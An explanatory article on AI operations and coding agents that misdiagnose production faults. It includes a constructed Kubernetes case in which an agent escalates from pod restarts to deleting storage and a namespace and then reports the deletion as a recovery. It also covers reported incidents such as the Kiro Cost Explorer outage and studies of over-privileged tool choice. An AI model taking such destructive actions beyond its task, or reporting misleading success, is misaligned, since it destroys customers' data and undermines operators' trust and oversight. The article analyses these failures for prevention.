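# When autonomous operations agents misread faults and damage production systems

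## What an operations agent does and what it can destroy

An operations agent is an AI system with tools to inspect and change the servers, databases, storage and networks that run a website or an app. Companies use these agents for part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the practice of keeping live services available, which includes repairing them at any hour. Some agents are built only for this work. Others are coding agents (programs that write and run software for a developer) that someone has given credentials for a cloud account. Most of the publicly known accidents involve coding agents.

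In those accidents an agent met a fault or an obstacle, misread it, and deleted a database, a disk, or sometimes a whole environment that customers depended on. Engineers call the live systems and data *production*, as opposed to staging and test copies, whose loss would do little harm.

### The repair loop

A repair starts with an alert. The agent gathers evidence, diagnoses the fault, takes an action and checks whether it worked. In AWS's *Optimize EKS operations with agents*, an example from Amazon's cloud division, a developer ships a new version of a small web service, and the operating system kills the program for using too much memory. A monitoring program detects the failure, collects the logs, the recent events and the machine's record of the kill, and calls the agent three seconds later. The agent then simultaneously searches the application's logs, its performance figures, the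 source code and the list of recent changes to the account. It finds a list in the new code that grows without limit, by about 20 megabytes a minute, and identifies the release that introduced it. The obvious action is to go back to the previous version and then check whether memory use stays flat.

*Execute Mitigations*, part of Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent, describes nearly the same sequence, with a check of the agent's permissions before the action. Its example is an alert at 3:47 a.m. Memory use on a production service has climbed for two hours to 94%, there has been no recent release, and a restart fixed a similar problem in the past. The agent proposes a restart, a person approves it, memory use falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved. That report may be premature, because a restart clears memory whatever had filled it. A reading taken straight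 afterwards would be just as low if the program were still leaking, so it can't confirm the agent's diagnosis.

Every step in the loop except the action only reads. Searching logs or listing servers does not change the system, and a mistake there does no damage until somebody or something acts on it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 records, defines each level of autonomy by the tools an agent may use to read, the tools it may use to write (that is, change something), and the gates it cannot bypass, such as policy checks, approvals and rollback rules. The lowest level is a read-only assistant, and the highest is a controller that keeps making changes and verifying the results by itself. The survey found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much thinner evidence for agents that change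 things.

Some changes, such as moving to a larger machine, are easy to undo. A *destructive action* removes data or running systems and may not be reversible. The harm depends on what the agent removed and which copies survive.

### What there is to delete

An online shop might run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines. The smallest unit that Kubernetes starts and restarts is the *pod*, which in this example is one running copy of the checkout program. Deleting a pod does little harm because a replacement normally appears within seconds, but it erases the pod's memory and its logs, which AWS warns may be the key evidence of why the pod failed. The replacement appears because of a *deployment*, a standing instruction to keep, say, five checkout pods running at a given version. If an agent deletes the deployment, all five pods stop and are not replaced.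 The shop can't take payments until someone submits the instruction again, but the record of past orders is intact.

That record is stored on a *persistent volume*, which outlasts any pod and is usually a disk rented from the cloud provider. The shop holds a claim on the volume. If someone deletes the claim, Kubernetes may also erase the disk and every order on it, depending on a setting. For disks that Kubernetes creates on request, the usual default is to erase. A *namespace* is a named section of the cluster that holds what belongs to one team or environment, such as deployments, passwords and storage claims. One short command deletes a namespace and everything in it, including the claims, so the disks may be erased too.

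A *snapshot* is a copy of a disk at one moment, normally kept in the same provider's storage. A *backup* is any copy kept to restore from, ideally stored elsewhere and under other credentials. If one of these is deleted, nobody notices that day because the shop keeps selling, but the shop has lost a way to undo another deletion. Some cloud services also delete a database's automatic backups along with the database. Even a good backup lacks the orders that came in after it ran.

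An agent's access depends on roles and tokens. A *role* is a named set of permissions, such as permission to restart anything in the checkout namespace. An *API token* is a secret string that a program presents to a service to act with such permissions. Deleting a role or token locks out every program that relied on it. This can cause an outage, which an administrator can end by issuing a replacement. A working token can do more harm, because the service often checks only the string. An agent that finds an administrator's token in a file can then act with the administrator's permissions, whatever its task was.

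Many companies create all of this with *Terraform*, a tool that takes a text description of the infrastructure they want and makes the cloud account match it. Terraform keeps a *state file* that records which real servers and databases correspond to which lines of the description. The *plan* command compares the description with the state file and the real account, then lists what Terraform would create, change or remove, without altering any infrastructure. *Apply* makes those changes. *Destroy* removes all the infrastructure recorded in the state file, which for the shop could include the network, the cluster and the database. Apply and destroy normally wait for the user to type "yes", but a command flag skips this confirmation.

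If the state file is lost, the shop keeps running, but Terraform no longer has a record of it. The next plan includes building a second shop, and an engineer has to match the real resources to the description again by hand.

### What the agents of late 2026 do alone

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell an operations agent that can investigate an alert with nobody watching, but the products differ in how they handle any action that follows.

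Amazon's product is AWS Ops Agent, formerly AWS DevOps Agent. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, an alert or a ticket automatically starts an investigation, which ends in a proposed plan. For most of 2026, the agent did nothing beyond this. On 25 August, according to its *Document history*, AWS documented the agent's ability to change customers' systems. On 2 December it added plans that an engineer runs one stage at a time and can stop or roll back. The agent shows the exact operation, its target and how to reverse it, and AWS states that nothing runs until a person approves.

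Three days after the August release, the engineer Takayama tested this in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (2026). The ready-made role that AWS supplies permits almost everything outside the management of accounts and identities. However, each approval produces temporary credentials for only one operation on the resources concerned, and that operation must be on a list that AWS maintains. In Takayama's test, the agent restored a missing network route after one click on "Approve". In another test, it could not restore a missing firewall rule, although that was the right repair, because the operation was not on the list. AWS also bars the agent from deleting servers, storage buckets, database tables and similar resources, even where the role allows it and a person has approved. People have to delete these themselves, with their own credentials.

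Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent starts with read-only access, and a customer has to grant it more. It works in one of two modes. In Review, it proposes a change to the infrastructure and waits for approval. In Autonomous, it makes the change and reports afterwards. As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Run modes* listed Review as the default for the agent as a whole, but Autonomous as the default for each incident response plan and scheduled task. The agent-wide setting applied only when a plan or task had no setting of its own. Three months earlier, a previous version of *Run modes* had listed Review as the default for response plans, and no plan could have more autonomy than the agent-wide setting allowed.

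Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, but a customer who grants write access, sets up a response plan and keeps the default mode gets an agent that repairs production systems without asking. An agent with only read access must still ask a person for temporary permission before it can change anything, even in Autonomous mode. In both modes, Microsoft blocks Azure commands that delete or remove, but the agent can still restart services, resize machines and assign roles.

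Microsoft reported in March 2026 that it ran more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and that they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents, though people may have been involved in some of those repairs. In November it extended the agent to customers' AWS and Google Cloud accounts, in preview and with the same run modes, according to Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog.

Google's Gemini Cloud Assist acts under two identities. In a chat it has the permissions of the person using it, and Google Cloud requires that person's explicit consent for every change. In the background it uses its own account, which by default can only read monitoring data and logs. An administrator must first turn on the background work, as Google Cloud's *Set up Proactive Mode* explains. It then produces a preliminary diagnosis with Google Cloud's recommended next steps. The chat side can change a wide range of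 systems. Bachman and Envid (2026) announced in *Gemini Cloud Assist* that it automates operations through Terraform and the standard command-line tools for Google Cloud and Kubernetes.

Google's engineers allow their own agents more autonomy than the company's customers get by default. Malesevic and Heiser write in *AI in SRE* that internal agents investigate incidents and in some cases mitigate them autonomously. They add that new agents start at levels where a person approves each action, and that every proposed action is assessed for risk based on current conditions. For example, taking a group of servers out of service may be low-risk on a quiet day but high-risk during a regional traffic peak.

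Some companies build their own operations agents. *How we build an autonomous SRE Agent for Kubernetes Deployments* (Johanson, 2026) describes one at the software company LangChain that can read an entire Kubernetes cluster on its own but needs approval to change anything. Johanson's team withheld some useful tools from the agent, including an upgrade command that rewrites dozens of resources not shown in the approval request.

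Coding agents are harder to generalize about. Many ask for confirmation before they run a command, but most let the user turn this off, and what a command can then reach depends on the credentials on the machine. In one setup that AWS describes, Amazon's coding agent Kiro runs unattended, with standing permission to edit files and use the command line. To fix a fault, it edits the files that describe the infrastructure and submits the change for review. A separate system puts the change into production after a developer accepts it. The review and the separate system are the safeguard, but if someone left production credentials on the machine where Kiro runs, Kiro could bypass both and reach the live database directly from the command line.

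The known accidents cluster among coding agents, probably partly because Amazon and Microsoft have blocked deletion in their operations agents, while a coding agent with an administrator's token can still delete. Coding agents also have far more users, so the raw number of accidents is a poor guide to which kind is safer.

### Wrong cause, wrong target, wrong remedy

An agent can go wrong in the loop in different ways, and the leaking web service from the AWS example can illustrate them.

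Suppose the agent concludes that the service keeps failing because its stored data are corrupt. This is a *wrong cause*, meaning that the agent blames something that is not producing the fault. The rest of its work may be competent. Wiping and rebuilding the store would be sensible if the data were corrupt, but here it would destroy good data and leave the leak in place.

Now suppose the agent finds the leak and decides to delete the faulty test copy of the service and create a new one, but runs the command against production, where the names differ by a few letters. In this *wrong target* failure, the agent diagnosed the fault correctly and chose a reasonable repair, but applied it to the wrong system.

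A *wrong remedy* is a bad repair for a fault that the agent has correctly understood and located. For example, the agent knows that it is working in production and that the new code leaks, but it deletes the whole namespace to get a clean start when rolling back one version would have been enough.

Wrong diagnoses and wrong remedies overlap, because an agent that misidentifies the cause of a fault will usually choose a repair that doesn't suit it. It helps to call a remedy wrong only if it would have been a poor choice even if the diagnosis had been correct. Otherwise the term would apply to nearly every accident and be useless.

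An agent can do all of this damage by accident, without anyone tampering with the evidence it reads. Bilal and colleagues list prompt manipulation alongside incorrect diagnosis and outdated evidence among the new kinds of failure, and an outsider who plants instructions in a log file may well get an agent to delete things. Defending against that kind of sabotage means keeping hostile text away from the agent or stopping the agent from following it.

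We can only sort a real accident under one of these headings if we have a record of what the agent saw and concluded before it acted, because a deleted database looks the same in each case. Companies rarely publish that record. Often the only evidence is the command, the damage, and an explanation the agent gave afterwards when its owner asked, which may not be the real reason it ran the command.

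## How a wrong diagnosis ends in a deletion

A wrong diagnosis becomes dangerous when a repair based on it fails and the agent tries a more drastic one instead of diagnosing the fault again. In the following example, the shop, the agent and the mistake are invented, but Kubernetes behaves as its documentation describes.

A small online shop runs one checkout pod, which saves orders on its own persistent volume. Whenever the checkout program starts, it connects to a payment service on another server, at port 8443. A port is a number that identifies which program on a machine a connection is for. At 2:00 p.m. an engineer edits the checkout's configuration file, types 8434 by mistake and restarts the pod. The program tries port 8434, writes "connection refused" as the last line of its log and exits after ten seconds. Kubernetes keeps restarting the program, with longer waits between attempts,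 and it keeps failing the same way, a cycle called a *crash loop*.

An alert fires at 2:03 and triggers an operations agent. The agent reads the last line of the log and concludes that the network had a *transient fault*, one that passes without repair. This is a reasonable first guess, because such faults are common and a restart often clears up their after-effects. But the port number had been changed, and the right repair is to restore the old one and restart the pod, which takes a minute and puts no data at risk.

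### Evidence that separates the two causes

The log line supports the agent's guess less than it seems to. According to the Linux manual page *connect(2)*, a program gets this error when nothing is listening at the remote address. An attempt that receives no answer ends in a timeout, and an unreachable network produces a different error. A refusal therefore usually means that the network carried the request to a machine and brought back a reply. The line makes a broken network unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a transient fault, since the payment service may have been down briefly while it restarted, and some firewalls also send refusals.

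The exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops, narrows the possible causes a little. The checkout exits with 1, which means that it stopped with an error. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot CrashLoopBackOff events* treats a 0 as a sign that the program finished normally, which is odd for a service meant to run all day. A code of 137 with the reason "OOMKilled" would mean that the operating system killed the program for using too much memory, as Google Cloud's *Put it all together* explains. The 1 is evidence against both, but it doesn't distinguish a network fault from a wrong port, because the checkout would exit with 1 after either.

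The previous run's log is more useful than the current one, which may be empty because each restart begins a new log. The command that fetches the current log also returns the previous one if given an extra option. The previous log shows the address that the program tried, ending in 8434, a few lines above the refusal. That number means little without the list of recent changes, which shows an edit from 8443 to 8434 just before the first crash.

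The pod has already restarted four times when the agent starts investigating, so a fault that lasted only seconds should have cleared. The agent can also check whether other pods reach the same payment service. The shop's refund program reaches it at port 8443, so the network and the payment service are both working and the fault lies with the checkout. Google Cloud suggests running such a test from inside the failing pod. That is awkward when the program runs for only ten seconds at a time, but another pod on the same machine is a good substitute.

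These checks only read or test, and together they might take a minute. In general, it makes sense to look at the program before the cluster. According to Google Cloud, a pod enters a crash loop only after Kubernetes has found a machine for it and downloaded its software, so much of the infrastructure must be working.

### Pauses that look like recovery

According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the wait before restarting a crashed program starts at 10 seconds and doubles with each crash, up to a cap of 300 seconds. It returns to 10 seconds once the program has run for ten minutes without a problem. These waits are meant to keep a faulty program from overloading its machine. Kubernetes' *KEP-4603* (2024), a design proposal for shorter waits, calculates that a program that crashes every ten seconds restarts about ten times in the first half-hour, including four times in the first five minutes.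 Administrators can lower the cap, so the waits differ between clusters.

During a wait, nothing crashes and no new errors reach the log. Once the waits reach the cap, the checkout fails for ten seconds and then waits five minutes. An agent that checks for recent errors at a random moment will do so during a wait about 97% of the time.

The pod's status can mislead during the other 3%. The practitioner's guide *CrashLoopBackOff* describes how it flips briefly to "Running" at each attempt before the next crash. An agent that restarts the pod and checks it immediately will probably see "Running" and may report a recovery.

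Even the alert can clear without a repair. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, describes in *CrashLoopBackOff to root cause in seconds* an alert that fires when the number of restarts in a rolling window crosses a threshold. Suppose the shop's threshold is more than three restarts in ten minutes, and the fourth restart sets off the alert at 2:03. If nobody touches the pod, the waits between restarts grow, and by 2:12 there have been no more than three restarts in the past ten minutes. The alert then clears, although the shop still can't take payments.

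An agent could also make the opposite mistake and treat a fault that is already fixed as permanent. If the payment service really had been down and then came back, the checkout might wait up to five minutes before trying again, a delay that *KEP-4603* lists among users' complaints. An agent that checked during that wait could conclude that the fault remained. To avoid both mistakes, the agent has to observe at least one full attempt and then confirm that the program keeps running. Ten minutes, the period Kubernetes uses to reset its waits, would be a reasonable standard, although *KEP-4603* calls the figure arbitrary.

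### What a failed restart is evidence for

Simple arithmetic with made-up numbers shows how quickly the agent should abandon its guess. Suppose that at the first crash there is a 70% chance of a transient fault and a 30% chance of a permanent one, such as a wrong port. A restart fixes a transient fault 80% of the time and a permanent one 2% of the time.

A restart can fail on a transient fault (0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14) or a permanent one (0.30 × 0.98 = 0.294). After one failure, the chance that the fault is transient is therefore 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.294), or about 32%. Each further failure cuts the odds of a transient fault to about a fifth of their previous value, so the chance is about 9% after two failures and about 2% after three.

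This treats restarts as independent, each with an 80% chance of clearing a transient fault. A long network outage breaks that assumption, because every restart during the outage fails for the same reason. In an extreme case, 80% of transient faults clear by the first restart and the other 20% outlast every restart the agent tries. The first failed restart is then as strong evidence against a transient fault as before, but later failures add almost none.

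| Failed restarts | Chance of a transient fault if restarts are independent | Chance if one long outage defeats every restart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 9% | 33% |
| 3 | 2% | 33% |

Real cases fall between the two columns. Kubernetes made four restarts in just over three minutes before the agent acted, and a five-minute outage would have made all four fail. The failed restarts still count as evidence. The 70% applied at the first crash, so an agent that responds to an alert about repeated restarts by starting again at 70% is ignoring evidence in the alert.

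A different kind of test, checking whether the refund program can still connect, is more useful than another restart. Suppose the program can connect in 10% of transient faults and 95% of permanent ones. If it does connect, the probability that the fault is transient falls from 70% to about 20%, a bigger drop than one failed restart produces. The test also doesn't depend on how long an outage lasts, and it changes nothing in the system.

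Failed restarts also don't support any particular stronger remedy. Deleting the disk could help only if something on it, such as corrupt data, were stopping the program. Suppose the chance of that was 1% at the start, out of the 30% for all permanent faults. After three failed restarts it has risen to about 3%, and it can never pass 3.3% however many restarts fail, because restarts fail just as reliably with a wrong port as with corrupt data. So the agent has good reason to drop the network theory but almost none to blame the disk. To tell a wrong port from corrupt data, it needs evidence that differs between the two, which the log and the list of changes contain.

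### From restarting a pod to deleting a disk

The agent in the constructed case doesn't do this arithmetic. It continues to believe that the network failed briefly, and each time a repair fails, it assumes the fault left something behind that a more thorough repair would clear.

At 2:04 the agent assumes that the checkout hung when the network failed, so it restarts the pod by deleting it and letting the deployment create a replacement. The replacement shows "Running" for ten seconds and then crashes. The agent should conclude that the new pod inherited the cause, and read the configuration. But the replacement is a new object, so its restart count begins at zero and the wait between restarts goes back to 10 seconds, which makes an old problem look recent. The deletion also removed the old pod's temporary files, and its logs unless the shop copies them elsewhere. The orders are safe because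 they are stored on a separate disk.

Next the agent **restarts the deployment**, which replaces every pod with a new one built from the same description. It reasons that one bad pod may have been a symptom of a wider problem. The shop has only one pod, so this repeats the previous repair, and its failure reveals little new. In a larger shop, a restart could do more damage, because pods that started before 2:00 would still hold the correct port in memory and their replacements would read the faulty file. Kubernetes normally replaces pods gradually, which limits the loss if the shop has set up a proper check that each new pod is ready for customers.

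The agent then infers that old connections are blocking new ones and that a complete stop will release them. It **scales the deployment to zero**, which removes every checkout pod, and waits before scaling it back to one. But the program has already stopped completely after every crash, so the agent has no reason to expect another stop to help. One command reverses the change, and the orders are still intact.

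In some clusters, however, the same command deletes data. Programs that store data often run under a *StatefulSet*, which is similar to a deployment but gives each pod a lasting name and its own claim on a disk. According to the Kubernetes documentation, scaling down a StatefulSet leaves its disks in place by default to protect the data. Kubernetes (2021) introduced an optional setting that deletes the claims on scale-down. Under its design document, *KEP-1847*, ordinary restarts and moves between machines do not trigger this deletion. An agent that learned on one cluster that scaling to zero is harmless could therefore lose a disk on another.

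When the checkout crashes again, the agent attributes the crash to the network connection of its node, the cluster machine it runs on, and **drains the node**. Draining closes a node to new pods and evicts nearly all the pods already there, including those of unrelated programs. Kubernetes starts the checkout on another node, where it crashes as before. Because the checkout has now failed on two machines, the agent should stop suspecting the machine. It could have learned this without draining the node, because the refund program had been connecting from there all along.

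Another command, *uncordon*, opens the node to new pods again, but it doesn't bring back what the eviction removed. Kubernetes' *kubectl drain* describes two safeguards that an agent can switch off. Draining stops if pods keep temporary data on the node, unless the user adds an option that accepts the loss of that data. It also stops if no deployment or similar instruction would recreate some of the pods, unless the user forces it. With both options, the agent could permanently remove other teams' work while trying to fix a checkout whose only fault is one wrong number.

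By now the agent has replaced the pod and the machine, and the fault remains. It correctly infers that the cause is something it hasn't replaced, but it settles on the disk without checking the configuration file, which it hasn't replaced either. It then deletes the volume claim, expecting to create a new one with clean storage.

The volume's *reclaim policy* determines whether this erases the orders, as Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes* explains. Under "Retain", the disk and its contents remain after the claim is deleted, and an administrator can attach them to a new claim by hand. Under "Delete", Kubernetes removes both its own record of the volume and the real disk at the cloud provider. Disks that Kubernetes creates on request inherit their policy from a *storage class*, the template used to create them, and the usual default is "Delete". An agent can read the policy with one harmless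 command. An administrator can also change it to "Retain" beforehand, which is the first step in Kubernetes' own instructions for replacing a claim.

As a further protection, Kubernetes postpones the deletion while any pod that uses the claim exists, even a crashing one, and shows the claim as "Terminating". An agent that expects the claim to disappear may mistake this for another fault, a stuck deletion. If it then scales the deployment to zero to free the claim, the protection ends and the deletion goes through. Each command looks minor on its own, and the scaling command, which triggers the erasure of the disk, contains no reference to storage.

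This is the first irreversible loss of customers' data in the sequence. Only a backup can bring the orders back. If the agent had a real reason to suspect corrupt data, it could have tested that by starting a second copy of the checkout on an empty disk and leaving the original alone. The copy would have crashed too, because its port would still have been wrong.

Some agents would go straight to a larger reset and delete the namespace, reasoning that the whole environment has become inconsistent. The protection for claims in use doesn't help here, because the command deletes the pods along with the claims. The disks are also not guaranteed to be deleted last. Kubernetes' *KEP-5080*, which proposes a fixed order of deletion, describes the process it set out to replace as semi-random.

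How much damage a deletion does depends on what is stored elsewhere. Blended Labs' *How I took down prod* is a first-hand account of an AI coding agent deleting a company's root Kubernetes configuration and taking production down. The company kept a full description of its infrastructure in a code repository, with a tool that makes the cluster match it, so recovery took three commands and 11 minutes. The shop could restore its deployment and configuration file from a similar repository, but not its orders, because the description doesn't include customer data.

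Up to the drain, the agent's repairs could pass as a clumsy series of experiments, and human engineers try things in much the same order. Each failure ruled out a possible cause. The agent's mistake was to treat every failure as a sign that it hadn't been thorough enough, so it kept the same diagnosis and tried repairs that could do more harm. A rule outside the agent that blocked further changes after two failed repairs would have stopped it before it scaled anything to zero.

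### When the deletion seems to work

If the agent has deleted the namespace, there is no checkout pod left to restart. The earlier restarts drop out of the ten-minute window and the alert clears. An agent that judges success by the alert then concludes that its most destructive action was the one that worked. The same thing happens, with less damage, when the agent scales the deployment to zero and checks the alerts before scaling back up.

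The alert rule counts failures, and a deleted service doesn't produce any. If the shop had counted completed payments, or if a program outside the cluster had made a test purchase every minute, the number of successes would have dropped to zero at 2:00 and stayed there through every attempted repair. These checks have to run outside anything the agent might delete, because monitoring in the shop's namespace would be deleted along with the shop.

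Missing data causes trouble even when nobody has deleted anything. Elastic's rule for its automated investigator is to report that no data are available when a search returns nothing, and not to treat the gap as a finding. The company's demonstration shows how hard that rule is to follow. In it, a program keeps running out of memory, and the investigator can't get memory readings for the crashing pods because they crash before they produce any. It still concludes with "high" confidence that the memory limit is too low for the current traffic. When asked about the same program through a chat tool, Elastic's system attributes the crashes to a limit too low for the program even to start, in a service that has been running out of memory on and off for weeks. Elastic presents the two answers as the same root cause, but a rise in traffic and a limit that was always too low are different faults.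 The confusion would do little harm here, because the first remedy the investigator proposes is a higher limit, which is easy to undo, but it would matter much more if the next step were a deletion.

The repairs also destroy the evidence that could correct the diagnosis. By default, Kubernetes keeps the logs of only one finished run when a program restarts, according to Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture*, so the crash loop has already been erasing the logs of the earliest crashes. Evicting a pod removes all of its logs. Once a pod has been fully deleted, no client can see its record, including the exit code and restart count. Deleting the namespace removes the configuration file that contains the wrong port. A team keeps part of this history if it sends its logs to separate storage, which Kubernetes recommends but doesn't provide.

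Suppose the shop's repository still has the old configuration because the engineer made the 2:00 edit directly in the cluster. The agent rebuilds the namespace from the repository, the checkout connects at port 8443, and the shop takes payments again, but its order history is empty. Changing two digits back would also have restored payments, but deleting the namespace destroyed the file that could prove it. The agent can truthfully report that the service recovered after a full reset, and a person reading that report would probably conclude that the environment had been damaged and that deleting it was drastic but necessary.

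## The view that permissions are to blame

An engineer investigating the shop's lost orders might ask why an agent called to fix a checkout program was able to delete a disk, rather than how the agent reasoned. On this view, agents will sometimes misread faults, as people do, and the harm depends on what their credentials allow. The remedy is *least privilege*, which gives a person or program only the authority its task requires, and *peer review*, in which a colleague checks a risky change before it goes ahead.

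The main attraction of restricting permissions is that nobody has to predict the agent's mistake. If the agent's role can't delete storage, the deletion fails whether the agent blamed the wrong cause, picked the wrong target or chose a needlessly drastic remedy. The limit still holds after the company switches to a new model. An administrator can also test it in advance by attempting a forbidden deletion, whereas no test covers every wrong conclusion an agent might draw from a log.

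Software without AI can also cause a serious outage. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour AWS failure in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Limiting a role's permissions restricts any engineer, script or agent that uses it. Such a limit would also have helped at PocketOS, a software company where a coding agent deleted production data using a token with overly broad permissions.

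A stricter version of the view holds that an agent should have fewer rights than the person it works for. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends separate identities, so that agents can't take on people's permissions. AWS's maturity scale for customers treats sharing roles between agents and people as a sign of the lowest level. AWS also labels requests that reach its services through the servers it runs for agents, so a customer can let an engineer delete a database but refuse the same request from the engineer's agent. An agent that skips those servers and uses the engineer's credentials on the command line would avoid the label.

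### The Cost Explorer outage

The best-known test of this view comes from Amazon. AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, failed in mainland China in mid-December 2025. The exact day is not public, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026). The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported the outage in February 2026 and linked it to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays that report in detail. Amazon first responded in comments to reporters, then published a statement on 20 February.

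| | The Financial Times' report | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Kiro did | Engineers let it make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | No confirmation or denial that Kiro deleted anything |
| Access | Kiro had its operator's permissions, and the engineers needed no second person's approval | A misconfigured role gave an engineer "broader permissions than expected" |
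| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | One system that customers use | An "extremely limited event": one service in one region, with no effect on computing, storage or databases and no customer inquiries |
| Part played by AI | Engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" | A "coincidence"; the same could happen with "any developer tool" or by hand |

Amazon accepted that AI tools were involved, and both sides describe too much access, but they disagree about whether the access or the agent's decision was the cause. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon's statement did not address the reported deletion. In the same article, Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, agreed with Amazon on the remedy but implicitly criticized the company. Middleton argued that engineers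 generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production at all, and that nobody should have so much access without peer review, "AI or not".

Amazon said publicly that the outage was in one of 39 regions worldwide, but told The Decoder that it was in one of two regions in mainland China. Both can be true, but the second gives a better idea of what customers there lost. Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS costs, wrote in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Cost Explorer failed across AWS's entire mainland China operation. Quinn added that Kiro had carried out the deletion through CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform. Quinn named no source for either detail, and Amazon has not confirmed either.

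Afterwards Amazon trained staff and made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

### What Kiro was trying to repair

Nobody outside Amazon knows what fault Kiro was given or how it interpreted the evidence. The newspaper's sources spoke only of "certain changes" and "an issue". Some blogs have since described a small bug, but no primary source supports that. Amazon has not published its internal postmortem.

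Without that record, we can't tell whether Kiro misidentified the cause, chose the wrong target or chose the wrong remedy. Rebuilding could also have been the right repair, done without a standby copy to serve customers in the meantime. Least privilege could have blocked the deletion in all of these cases, which is the best argument for blaming permissions. But if rebuilding was right, blocking it would have left the original fault in place until a person took over.

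It is also unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but not whether it asked on that occasion. An engineer may have agreed to the deletion, or may have turned the requests off, in which case Kiro could have acted alone. The "without intervention" remark by a senior AWS employee suggests that Kiro acted alone, but the employee was describing two outages at once.

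### Amazon's changing account of a second incident

The other outage reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, another of Amazon's AI coding tools. Amazon first said that "in both instances, this was user error, not AI error", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*. It added that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". AWS told The Decoder in a statement that it had added safeguards "following these events", in the plural.

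In its public statement of 20 February, Amazon described only the December outage and called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the second event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon, although the statement had sounded like a denial that anything else had happened.

These comments can be reconciled. An incident in another part of Amazon would not have affected a customer-facing AWS service, and it would be false to say that it had affected AWS. The denial was therefore about where the incident happened. It did not retract the earlier comment that user error was to blame in "both instances", or rule out that Amazon Q played a part. The location matters for counting AWS outages, but much less for judging whether Amazon's engineers had given AI tools too much access.

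### The Amazon.com outages of March 2026

A similar argument broke out three weeks later over Amazon's retail site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, recounts a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents in one week. In one, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Amazon discussed the outages at an operations meeting on 10 March.

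An internal document prepared for that meeting at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference before the meeting. Roytburg attributes this account to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, credits CNBC with reporting the removal. The edit might have corrected an error or hidden an embarrassing finding, and no public information shows which. Neither version would show what any agent had diagnosed.

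Amazon replied on 11 March that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have.

The two sides also disagreed about the remedy. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing such a rule. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, had promised "controlled friction" for changes to its most critical parts.

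If Amazon's version is right, the narrower form of the permissions view does not cover this incident. The AI tool gave advice and an engineer who was allowed to change production acted on it, so removing the tool's own write access would not have helped. Tighter limits on how far any one change can spread would have reduced the damage, as Amazon's explanation suggests. But it is hard to accept that the cause was unrelated to AI when the engineer was following the tool's mistaken advice. Outdated documentation, a bad inference and weak limits all seem to have contributed.

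### Identical permissions, different choices

Amazon's claim that "any developer tool" could have caused the December outage is true in the sense that the misconfigured role would have let other tools delete the environment too. But with an ordinary command-line tool, a person has to decide to delete the environment and type the command, whereas Kiro made that decision, according to the newspaper's sources. AWS's own *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* calls agentic systems "a qualitative shift in how software operates", because they plan and carry out sequences of actions instead of executing fixed instructions. A misconfigured role is therefore more dangerous with an agent that tends to delete things than with one that rarely does.

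Experiments can separate the two factors by giving different agents the same permissions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 simulated scenarios to do this. Each has a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three of the tools have limited powers, and the other three have more than the task needs. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager, and it can either use the normal personnel system or bypass the checks by writing directly to the database. The first call to each limited tool returns a temporary error, and a second call succeeds.

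Yang and colleagues measured how often an agent used an over-powerful tool without first trying a limited one. On infrastructure tasks, the rate ranged from 7.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.3% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Every model had the same tools and the same authority to use them, so permissions can't account for the difference.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models in October and found a similar spread over all tasks, from 1.5% to 63.4%. When they removed the errors, two small Qwen models used an over-powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. With the errors, the same models turned to one before trying all the limited tools in 56.6% and 63.4% of scenarios. Most of the models' excessive use of powerful tools came from treating a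 transient fault as a reason for stronger action, much as the shop's agent did with its failed restarts.

These rates don't carry over directly to real operations, because the scenarios are simulations and companies now have newer models than the ones tested. A model can also have a low rate because it gives up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only about a fifth of the tasks in the October study, because it usually tried each limited tool once and then reported the failure. An operations team might well prefer that to a deletion, but a person would still have to finish the repair.

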